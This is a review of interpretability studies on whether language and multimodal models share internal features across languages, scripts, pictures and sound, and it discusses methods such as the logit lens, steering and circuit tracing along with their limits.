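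The researchers also inserted the averaged concept into a prompt that asks for a definition. Llama 2's definitions were about as close to those in a multilingual dictionary as the ones it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. The translation result held in six other models, including the much larger Llama 2 70B.

These results are good evidence that the model can use a concept regardless of the language it came from. The representations could still differ slightly between languages, because versions that point in nearly the same direction would also survive averaging. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways. They also tested only simple concepts, many of which can be drawn. They did not test a word such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, which has no ready equivalent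 in many languages.

The order in which a model determines the language and the concept may depend on the task. Like Llama 2, Haiku had features for the language in its first few layers and features for the operation in later ones. But Dumas and colleagues point out that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

### Grammar in 23 languages

Concepts such as "lemon" and "small" have equivalents in most languages. Grammar is a harder case, because languages differ in which distinctions they make and how they mark them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler et al., 2025) looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts in 23 languages. It studied Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mainly on English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for those 23 languages.

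For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from middle-layer activations, such as whether a German sentence contains a plural. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, estimated how much each of its features affected each classifier, and kept the 32 with the largest effect. The overlap between languages, again measured as intersection over union, reached 50% for some concepts, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

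They next ablated features and measured how well the classifiers still worked. They defined a multilingual feature as one that appeared in the top 32 for at least two languages. Removing all of these features from Llama reduced the classifiers' average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. A fairly small number of features shared by many languages therefore carried most of the information the classifiers relied on.

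The researchers added the classifiers, however, and the model may not use the information that a classifier detects. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features affected a classifier strongly but affected the text the model wrote much less, so they also steered Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For each concept, they chose one feature whose activity was easy to interpret and set that activity to a multiple of its highest observed value.

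Changing a single feature often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or changed its number or gender, usually without affecting other grammatical concepts. This is better evidence that the model uses the features, because the effect appeared in the text it generated. For some concepts, one feature was not enough, and the best strength for the change varied by concept and language. Very high strengths sometimes produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly.

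The autoencoders' training text might also have exaggerated how much the languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mostly on English, which left little opportunity to learn features specific to a language such as Turkish. They tested how well the Llama autoencoder preserved the model's predictions in several languages. On a scale where 1 means no loss, it scored 0.93 for English, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The autoencoder worked outside English, but it missed more in the languages least like English, and some of what it missed could be specific to those languages.

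Different grammatical concepts also overlapped, by 13.9% on average. The overlap was much higher for masculine gender and singular number, at 40.6%. Many languages mark these two together, as French does with the pronoun "il". A feature that combines them would be useful for writing French, but it wouldn't match either grammatical concept on its own.

Later research suggests that the sharing depends on what each language's grammar requires. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The circuits partly overlapped, and the shared parts had partly similar roles. Overlap was greatest between languages in which the verb has to change visibly, and which languages they were mattered less. *The Same but Different* compared English and Chinese and found evidence that models use the same circuit where the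 two languages have the same grammatical process. A feature for plural subjects can help a model choose the verb form in English and German, but Chinese verbs don't change with their subjects, so that step is unnecessary in Chinese.

### Tests on open models

Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat Lindsey and colleagues' experiments on it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, included a graph of the French prompt about "petit" for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. They found that the method reproduced many of the earlier results on open models, but in many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important parts of a circuit. They also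 stress that each graph shows what a model did with one prompt, not its general method, so similar graphs for three sentences are weak evidence about how the model handles opposites in general.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which let them control the mixture of languages. The training text was in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of it. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language so that the features would not favour the dominant one.

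They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Each p is the share of the feature's active passages that are in a given language. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active in only one language scores 0. A feature that is active equally often in French and German, and never in the other three, scores 0.43.

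In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. The pattern appeared even in a model trained without English. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also had this pattern, but the researchers' 4-layer models did not, so a model may need a certain depth to develop separate stages. The overlap in Haiku followed the same pattern across the layers, although the two studies used different models, texts and measures.

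The circuits Harrasse and colleagues traced were less uniform across types of words. For words with a meaning of their own, such as "seasons" after a list of all four, the middle of the graph consisted mostly of multilingual features. The circuits for determiners, words like "the" and "a", remained largely specific to one language. That fits the results on verb agreement, because determiners depend on grammatical gender in French and German but not in English.

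In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through a model's neurons, avoiding the errors that a transcoder introduces. On a standard test of English verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour. They also repeated another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, in which a model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, small groups of neurons carried out single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering them changed the answer. Neither test compared languages, but the same method could show whether other models use the same neurons to find opposites in different languages, as Haiku does with its antonym features.

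### Why performance still differs between languages

Language models often answer a question correctly in one language but not in another, which we wouldn't expect if they computed with the same features in both. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that correctly answer multi-step factual questions in English but fail on the same questions in another language. The model might lack the facts in the second language, or it might have them but be unable to retrieve them when asked in that language.

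Harrasse and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least for small models. Their tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, often broke Arabic words into small fragments even though they had trained it on equal amounts of each language. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words, leaving less of the network to work out their meaning, and the connections to the important groups of features were weaker. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the late layers, which turn shared features back into words of one language, changed the most. The features in the middle layers changed much less.

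## Is the shared representation neutral, English or tied to a script?

Language models use many of the same features in different languages, mostly in their middle layers, but those features could still favour one language. A model trained mostly on English might convert every prompt into something close to English, work out the answer there and translate it at the end. It might instead represent meanings neutrally and favour English only when producing words. A third possibility is that the shared representation doesn't depend on English and would form in much the same way without it. Researchers have found some evidence for each view. A 2026 study suggests that a language's script may matter as much as the language itself.

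### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models use English as an internal step when processing other languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese only 0.13%. With so little Chinese to learn from, a model could do well by translating a Chinese prompt into English internally, then translating its answer back.

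The researchers used the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last. A model normally chooses its next token only after the final layer, by comparing the residual stream with a learned list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary:

score of token t = uₜ · h

Here h is the residual stream and uₜ is the list for token t. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, and each extra point of score makes a token about 2.7 times as likely. Because the residual stream has the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply the same formula halfway through the network and see which token has the highest score.

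One prompt, which contained no English, gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the two words directly. In the 80-layer version of Llama 2, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word then dominated until layer 70, and the Chinese word took over in the last ten layers.

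The pattern was the same when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. English came first even when the task was only to repeat a German, French or Russian word. But when the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together. Tokenization may explain this exception, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The model seems to go through English less when it has a single token for the word it needs.

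### Why an English reading need not mean English thought

The logit lens measures only how well the residual stream aligns with the tokens' unembedding vectors. It misses any component orthogonal to all of those vectors, even if later layers use that component.

An invented example shows how the lens can mislead. Suppose the residual stream has three entries: one for the concept of a flower, one for the language (positive for English, negative for Chinese) and one for everything else the model tracks. The English token "flower" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Chinese token has (0.6, −0.8, 0). In a middle layer, the residual stream is (5, 0, 12). "Flower" scores 0.8 × 5 = 4 and the Chinese word scores 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the lens ranks English higher even though the language entry is zero. The 12, the largest entry, affects neither score. If a later layer changes the language entry to −5,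 the scores become 1 and 7, and the model writes the Chinese word.

The English token ranks highest in the middle layer because it lies closer to the concept. Wendler and colleagues think something similar happens in Llama 2, because its training data contained so much more English. They found that the residual stream aligned with the tokens only about a fifth as closely as the tokens align with one another, until the alignment rose in the last ten layers. Most of what the middle layers contain is therefore unrelated to the next word in any language. On this account, the model works with concepts rather than English words, but those concepts are biased towards English.

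The lens can't confirm that account because it misses most of what the middle layers contain. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because averaging a concept over five languages would preserve it whether the model represented it neutrally or had already turned all five words into the same English word.

### Choosing content words in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main decisions in a space close to English. They had four open models write 720 sentences each. For every word a model wrote, they checked whether the English equivalent appeared in the logit lens readings.

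For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Mandarin is a useful case because it shares no spellings with English. Dutch and English both use the word "water", so when the lens shows that word, it could be from either language.

The English readings were mostly for nouns and verbs. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in the circuits they traced, where words with their own meaning relied on shared features but determiners did not.

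Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector for a topic to the residual stream while the model wrote. They made a separate vector in each language by taking the difference between the model's activations on sentences about the topic and its activations on other sentences. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence was coherent and contained the intended word. English vectors worked best, even when the model was writing in another language and could be steered with a vector made from that language.

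This is better evidence than the lens because it shows an effect on the models' output. Schut and colleagues argue that if the space were neutral, vectors from all the languages should work about equally well. But the models may represent English sentences more accurately because they were trained on so many more of them. The English vector would be a less noisy estimate of a direction that belongs to no one language. The vectors for one topic did point in similar directions across languages, though part of the difference between them came from the language. Comparing the English vector with the average of vectors from several other languages would help to separate the two explanations.

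### English as the default output

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses truly multilingual features in its middle layers but favours English when it produces a word. In their graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small", the shared features that promote "large" often had stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese one. The French and Chinese answers relied more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

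The features for an English quotation mark promoted the English word mostly indirectly, by suppressing other features that hold back the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. Haiku therefore seems to need a signal to switch away from English, and the English context mainly prevents that signal.

This would also explain the logit lens results. If shared features point towards English words, reading them before the language-specific features act will produce English. The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few simple prompts, but two other findings fit it. Schut and colleagues blended Llama's activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and German. The answers stayed about as accurate as in the original languages, but Llama was most likely to answer in English. If English is the default, a model should also need fewer units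 to mark it. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that English had the fewest language-specific neurons in all the models it examined.

### Models trained with little or no English

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether a shared space requires English. They scored how evenly a feature's activity is spread across languages, from 0 (one language only) to 1 (all languages equally). In their 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers, whether English made up 20% or 90% of the training text. Scores followed the same curve in a model trained without English, on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

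A shared space can therefore form without English. This doesn't mean that the space is neutral in a model that does learn English, because the score is not very sensitive to a lean towards one language. Suppose 60% of the passages that activate a feature are English and 10% are in each of the other four languages. Its score is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 log 0.1) / log 5 ≈ 0.76

which is much closer to 1 than to 0. The score also depends only on when a feature is active, not on which words it promotes. A feature could score 1 and still have its strongest connection to an English word, as some of Haiku's features do.

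Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space "a fundamental architectural property". Their 12-layer models have about 178 million parameters, and the largest Llama 2 model is nearly 400 times as big. The researchers found the same rise and fall in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, but that model had learned English, so the result can't show what a larger model would do without English.

The experiments also varied the training text much more than the architecture. The 4-layer models, which lacked the pattern, were trained on translated short stories instead of web pages, so having few layers may not be the only reason they lacked it. All the models had the same training objective, which could explain the sharing as well as the architecture could.

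In at least one case, the mix of languages in the training data affected which features were shared. When Harrasse and colleagues asked models for the opposite of "men", prompts in most languages activated a group of features for men and women. In the model trained on 90% English, Arabic prompts didn't activate this group, and adding it by hand restored the correct answer. Arabic prompts did activate it when English made up 50% of the training data.

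They also report that as the share of English grew, the overlap between features specific to other languages and those specific to English rose from about 77% to 84%. These figures are hard to interpret because a feature counts as specific to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its passages were split exactly evenly between them, which can't be true of 77% of the features.

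### How researchers find language-specific units

Besides shared features, a model needs a way to track which language it is reading or writing. The usual method for finding the neurons involved comes from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). Researchers measure how often each neuron is active in each language, scale these rates to add up to 1, and calculate their entropy. Harrasse and colleagues calculated their score in nearly the same way, but here the researchers keep the neurons with the lowest entropy.

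Low entropy alone doesn't show that a neuron is language-specific. A neuron active only on three Thai words would have an entropy of zero but would hardly be a marker of Thai. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) therefore describes a filter that first keeps only neurons with unusually high activity in at least one language.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, adapted the method to dictionary features in Llama-3.2-1B. To count as language-specific, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one of 15 languages, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half its highest rate. Only 540 of about two million features passed. Most were in the middle and late layers, while equally frequent features shared by nine or more languages were mostly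 in the early and middle layers. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*. They compared the average activity of each dictionary feature on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and picked the features with the largest differences. Raising one of these features at a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 models changed the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French in up to 90% of cases.

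Chou and colleagues also report that the text kept its meaning, based on an automatic measure of similarity. One of their examples suggests that the measure is lenient. Asked to complete a sentence about why artificial intelligence is important, the unmodified model wrote that it can help solve problems. The Spanish version was on a similar topic but gave a different answer, about how no other animal can have human intelligence.

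### Hindi in Latin letters

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such units mark a language or only its script by changing the script but not the words. They used software to convert sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean into Latin letters, once with accents and similar marks and once without. They then selected the language-specific neurons and dictionary features separately for each version and measured the overlap as intersection over union.

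In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the units for native and romanised text was mostly below 0.3. It should be much higher if the units marked Hindi regardless of script. Even removing the accents from romanised text produced a largely different set of units. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, so writing Hindi in Latin letters does not make the model process it like English.

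Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Chinese, the overlap in units between normal and shuffled text was often above 0.7. The units therefore depend more on letters and tokens than on word order.

Neuron overlap between scripts peaked at only about 0.3 in the middle layers and then fell again. A change of script also changes the tokens, but that would explain only a difference in the first layers. Unfamiliarity with romanised text doesn't seem to explain the low overlap either, because Verma and colleagues also found it in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, larger models that could translate romanised text fairly well.

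The study's selection method doesn't support its general conclusion that models process different scripts through separate internal spaces. A dictionary feature qualified only if it was active in at least 98% of the examples in some language. A feature for lemons or the Golden Gate Bridge would never pass, because few texts mention either. For neurons, the method kept only the 1% with the lowest entropy, which excludes any that are active evenly across languages. The study therefore compares units that mark a language or script, and provides little evidence about features for particular meanings. The method also partly causes the low overlap with English, since a unit that is active mainly on romanised Hindi cannot be very active on English.

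Features for meaning can cross scripts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on sentences in Korean, Russian and Greek, although CLIP's "positivity" neuron responded only to words in the Latin alphabet, as far as Goh and colleagues could find. A more direct test would apply Lindsey and colleagues' overlap measure to paragraphs and their romanised versions, counting all active features instead of only the language-specific ones.

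Verma and colleagues also tested two groups of Hindi neurons, those selected in both scripts and those selected only in the native script, by replacing each group's activity with its average on English text. Replacing the neurons selected in both scripts raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, by only 5%. Replacing those selected only in the native script reduced perplexity to 0.31 of its original value, because the model switched to writing fluent English. In Llama-3-8B, replacing native-script-only neurons instead multiplied perplexity by 7.74.

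The native-script neurons seem to help control which language the model writes. The other group's small effect is harder to interpret. Those neurons might carry the same information in Hindi and English, so that swapping their values changes little, or they might matter less.

### When does a model settle on a language?

If language and meaning are partly separate, a model could determine one before the other. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) looked for the layers at which each becomes available, mainly in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers.

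The researchers began with sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the successful prompt into the same place in the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

An improvement could mean that the copied activations carried the sentence's content or only an instruction such as "write English". To distinguish these, the researchers repeated the experiment with activations from an unrelated sentence and with an average over all the successful prompts. They also tried adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts. Only activations from the matching sentence could supply its content.

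In the first set of tests, the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one for another language. Copying had almost no effect before layer 15. The researchers scored each output from 0 to 100 for similarity to a correct English translation. Copying at layer 15 raised that score by about 8 points, and copying at layer 16 by 28.5. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were then in English, depending on the pair of translation directions. The increase in score was the same whether the activations came from the matching sentence or an unrelated one, so at this point they carried the language but apparently nothing about the sentence.

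When both prompts asked for the same language, only content could improve the translation. Translations scored 0.43 points higher with the matching sentence than with an unrelated one at layer 16, and 4.43 points higher at layer 17. A multiple-choice reading test gave a clearer result. With activations from the matching question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With activations from an unrelated question, it stayed at about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

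The choice between closely related languages came later. Copying activations from a prompt that asked for Swedish into one that asked for Norwegian Nynorsk had its effect at around layer 24, and even then switched no more than 12% of the outputs. For Ukrainian and Russian, the figure was 8%. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
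| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content transfers | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English built up over several layers instead of happening at one, so the first two stages were less distinct.

The experiments support the order of the stages well, but they don't establish that the early signal is an English default, as Qian and Scherrer describe it. The copied activations came from prompts that asked for English. If layer 16 contained the same English signal whatever the prompt asked for, copying its activations from one prompt to another would not have changed the output language. The tests show that a request for English takes effect early, before the choice between two related languages. Models may also settle the language before the content when the requested language isn't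 English. In Dumas and colleagues' example, Llama 2 carried the instruction to write Italian several layers before it carried the concept.

The researchers also tried to reproduce the switch to English with dictionary features. Copying the matching activations, or using averages, put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English. Changing three to seven hand-checked features per layer left the share of English outputs at its original 0% to 5%. At layers 15 and 16, the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction that separates English from the other languages. In this case, the dictionary failed to capture much of a signal that strongly affects the output.

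The opposite happened with related languages. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the direction that separates one language from the other, but changing the features Qian and Scherrer had identified did not switch the output language. This may be partly because they edited only the last token of the prompt, which comes just after the name of the target language, so the model could still get the language from the name.

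## Do pictures, sound and text share features in multimodal models?

A language model receives Hindi and English sentences as tokens from a single vocabulary, but a separate network first converts pictures and recordings into lists of numbers that correspond to no word. The language model could turn these lists into the features it already uses for text, as Claude 3 Sonnet seems to do with photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, or it could keep separate features for each modality (medium of input). Researchers have found some of both. In vision-language models, shared features appear mostly in later layers, while the early processing of a picture relies on components that matter little when the same information is given as text.

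### How a picture enters a language model

Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder, an adapter and a language model, as Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. The encoder, which often comes from a CLIP-style model, cuts the picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. The adapter converts each list into one that the language model can process alongside its text tokens. The simplest adapter is a linear map:

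image token = Wv + b

Here v is the encoder's list for a patch, W is a table of learned weights and b is a learned list of constants.

Google's Gemma-3-4B resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Its encoder divides the picture into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, which the model pools into 256 image tokens. Image and text tokens are both lists of 2,560 numbers, and the same 34 layers process both. Unlike a text token, an image token can also draw on later tokens in the same picture.

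This design makes shared features possible but doesn't guarantee them. A residual stream with 2,560 entries can easily hold one direction for horses in pictures and another for horses in text.

### Joining models that learned separately

One way to test whether a model's text features can also serve for pictures is to connect a language model trained only on text to an image encoder trained only on pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and about six billion parameters, and the image encoder BEIT. They trained a linear map between the two on captioned pictures while keeping the weights of both models frozen. They compare this to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they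 knew by touch.

The linear map did not turn pictures into words by itself. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers found the vocabulary tokens nearest to the image tokens and scored how well those words fitted the picture. The words averaged 19.17, no better than random lists of numbers (19.22), while nouns from people's descriptions scored 27.89. GPT-J still wrote reasonable captions, so most of the translation must have happened in its own layers.

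To find the neurons responsible, the researchers estimated how much each one contributed to the first noun in the caption:

contribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here a measures the neuron's response to the picture, and y is GPT-J's score for the noun. The contribution is large when the neuron responds strongly and a small change in its response would alter the score. They also applied GPT-J's final layer to each neuron's output weights to see which words the neuron promotes. About half of the 100 top-scoring neurons for each picture promoted mostly English words. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and promotes "horses", "ponies" and "ridden".

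Ablating up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers had little effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the top-scoring neurons to write captions. But the result is only weak evidence about any one neuron, because 6,400 is about 1.4% of all GPT-J's neurons, and the researchers ranked neurons for the same noun whose probability they then measured.

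Schwettmann and colleagues call these neurons multimodal because pictures activate them and they promote words. A neuron can meet this definition by responding to a photograph of a horse, even if it doesn't respond to the word "horse" in a prompt. But since GPT-J's weights never changed, its horse neuron must have promoted the same words before the model received any pictures.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether pictures activate features that a model uses for text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, they joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B, again with a linear map. Because the language model had not changed, they could use existing dictionaries of its text features. They measured three things at each of its 26 layers:

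- how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the image tokens
- how many dictionary features it needed to do so
- whether the descriptions of the most active features fitted the picture

The first two measurements used 5,000 examples and the third used 1,000. For the third, the researchers excluded features active on a large share of inputs. They then gave GPT-4o the descriptions of the three strongest remaining features and asked whether any description closely matched something in the picture.

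All three measurements levelled off at about layer 18. In earlier layers, the dictionary rebuilt the image tokens poorly, and the features it used seldom had much to do with the picture. The first two measurements could improve just because image tokens become less unusual, so the third is the best evidence that pictures activate text features with the right meaning. The third test was lenient, though, because only one of three descriptions had to fit.

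Layer 18 of 26 seems late compared with GPT-J, where most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. The models differ, which may explain the gap, but both results could also hold in a single model. A neuron in an early layer can respond to a horse and add a little of the "horse" direction to an image token, while most of that token's representation is still unlike that of text.

### Features that respond to pictures and words

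In most vision-language models, the language model isn't kept frozen, so it can develop new features as it trains further on pictures. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, an open model trained this way. They trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of image and text tokens at five layers, from layer 8 to layer 24. Human raters then separately described the pictures and the text that activated a feature, and judged whether the two descriptions matched.

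The raters judged more features and more neurons to be multimodal in later layers than in earlier ones. The sample size is unclear because the paper gives a total of 250 features, which doesn't match its description of 25 dictionary features and 50 neurons from five layers, whether those numbers are per layer or overall.

In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) counted such features in a related model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 features of a dictionary for layer 24. A larger model described what each feature's top five pictures had in common and, separately, what its top five texts had in common. The researchers classed a feature as multimodal if two CLIP-style models both gave the two descriptions a similarity score above 0.8. They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones,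 so fewer than 5% of the features they could classify were multimodal.

That count rises to 223 with a threshold of 0.7 and falls to 23 with a threshold of 0.9. The method may also make the descriptions too similar, because the larger model was given the accompanying question and answer when it described the pictures, and the accompanying pictures when it described the texts.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, by Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), reports a more favourable but weaker result. The researchers asked LLaVA 1.5 questions such as "What is a clock?" without a picture, then gave it a picture of the same thing and asked for a description. For nearly all the categories they examined, similar dictionary features were among the most active in both cases. However, the features in the second case came from LLaVA's written response, not the image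 tokens, so the experiment may have compared only text with text. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary and qualitative.

Rajaram and colleagues used steering to test whether a model uses shared features to interpret a picture, since none of these counts shows that it does. They first made vectors from pictures by averaging the image-token activations for one ImageNet category and subtracting the average for another. Adding such a vector to a picture's image tokens changed what the model described. When they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

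They then made vectors for the same kind of category from text, using either the model's output weights for the category names or its activations on those names. These vectors did no better than random ones, though they should have worked too if pictures of pizza and the word "pizza" shared a direction.

Rajaram and colleagues attribute this to timing. The image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers, after the model has stopped using them. Steering with picture vectors worked best in the earlier layers, and setting every image token to zero after layer 12 barely harmed the model's descriptions. That last test is less convincing than it sounds, because the researchers scored only how coherent the descriptions were. A model that had lost the picture could still write a coherent description of something else.

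### Tracing circuits from a picture to an answer

Yang and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, using a transcoder for each of its 34 layers. They trained the transcoders on text, captioned pictures and questions about pictures. To interpret a feature active on image tokens, they looked at which parts of the picture the encoder had attended to. They grouped the features into circuits by hand.

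Features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. Features in earlier layers mostly belonged to one modality, and even high layers kept some features based on appearance. Sea otters, seals and beavers activated some of the same features because they look alike. When the picture showed the sum 1 + 2, the middle layers contained visual features for the numeral 3, which was not in the picture. The model therefore seems to do some arithmetic with visual features before turning the result into a word.

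In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on visual features for Earth, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with a picture of Earth. The later features and the model's answer both changed to Earth. So features specific to pictures can feed into later features related to a planet's name, but the swap doesn't show whether text about Mars would use those later features too.

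These findings come from one model and a few hand-traced examples. The researchers judged the effects of their interventions qualitatively, and they intervened on a version of the model in which the transcoders had replaced the original blocks of neurons.

### Angry voices and the word "angry"

The most systematic evidence for shared units comes from audio-language models. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that combine an audio encoder with a language model. They used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's emotion, the speaker's gender, the language spoken and the animal making a sound. The attributes have 24 labels in total, such as "angry" and "frog". For each label, they also wrote five short descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry."

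For every neuron, they calculated how distinctive its activity was for a label c:

s(c) = average activity for c − average activity for the other labels of that attribute

The researchers did this separately for recordings and for text, took the 100 or 200 neurons with the highest values in each, and measured the overlap as intersection over union. Matching labels, such as an angry voice and a description of an angry voice, shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and attribute they could test. They couldn't test gender this way because it has only two labels.

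The overlap was still far from complete. The average reported for emotion, for example, was 0.121, so about 22 of every 100 neurons on one list were also on the other.

Earlier studies mostly looked for such sharing by comparing whole lists of activations. Lin and colleagues show that this can fail because most neurons' activity has little to do with any particular label and obscures the few neurons that matter. When they compared whole lists, matching labels explained less than 2% of the variation in cosine similarity for emotion, gender and language in every model. When they compared the sets of distinctive neurons instead, matching labels explained between 9% and 92% of the variation, depending on the model and attribute.

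The researchers then steered the shared neurons while the models listened to recordings. For a recording of a sad voice and the target "happy", the new activity of each shared neuron was

new activity = old activity + λ × (average for "happy" text − average for "sad" text)

where λ sets the strength. The change came entirely from text, so any effect on the answer would show that text and sound use these neurons in a similar way. At its strongest, this made one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, answer "happy" for every silent recording. Without steering it did so for 20% of them, and the best of five random sets of neurons raised that to 45%.

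In a separate test, the researchers switched off larger and larger sets of the shared neurons for one attribute and recorded when accuracy began to fall. They counted the effect as selective if accuracy on that attribute fell before accuracy on the other three.

| Model | Labels for which steering beat random neurons | Attributes with a selective effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
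| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

Switching off 1,618 neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni impaired its recognition of emotion, while its performance on the other tasks did not drop until 71,812 were off. The result was less clear in Audio Flamingo 3, which lost accuracy on gender only after the researchers had switched off 74,073 neurons. That effect was selective in just 39% of repeated samples of the test data.

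The neurons might respond to an emotion in a voice but only to a particular word in text. Lin and colleagues tested this by replacing the emotion label in the text descriptions with a synonym, such as "furious" for "angry". The new descriptions picked out largely the same neurons, and switching these off had nearly the same effect as switching off the original set. This supports the claim that sound and text share features better than most of the evidence from pictures, although the labels are few and broad.

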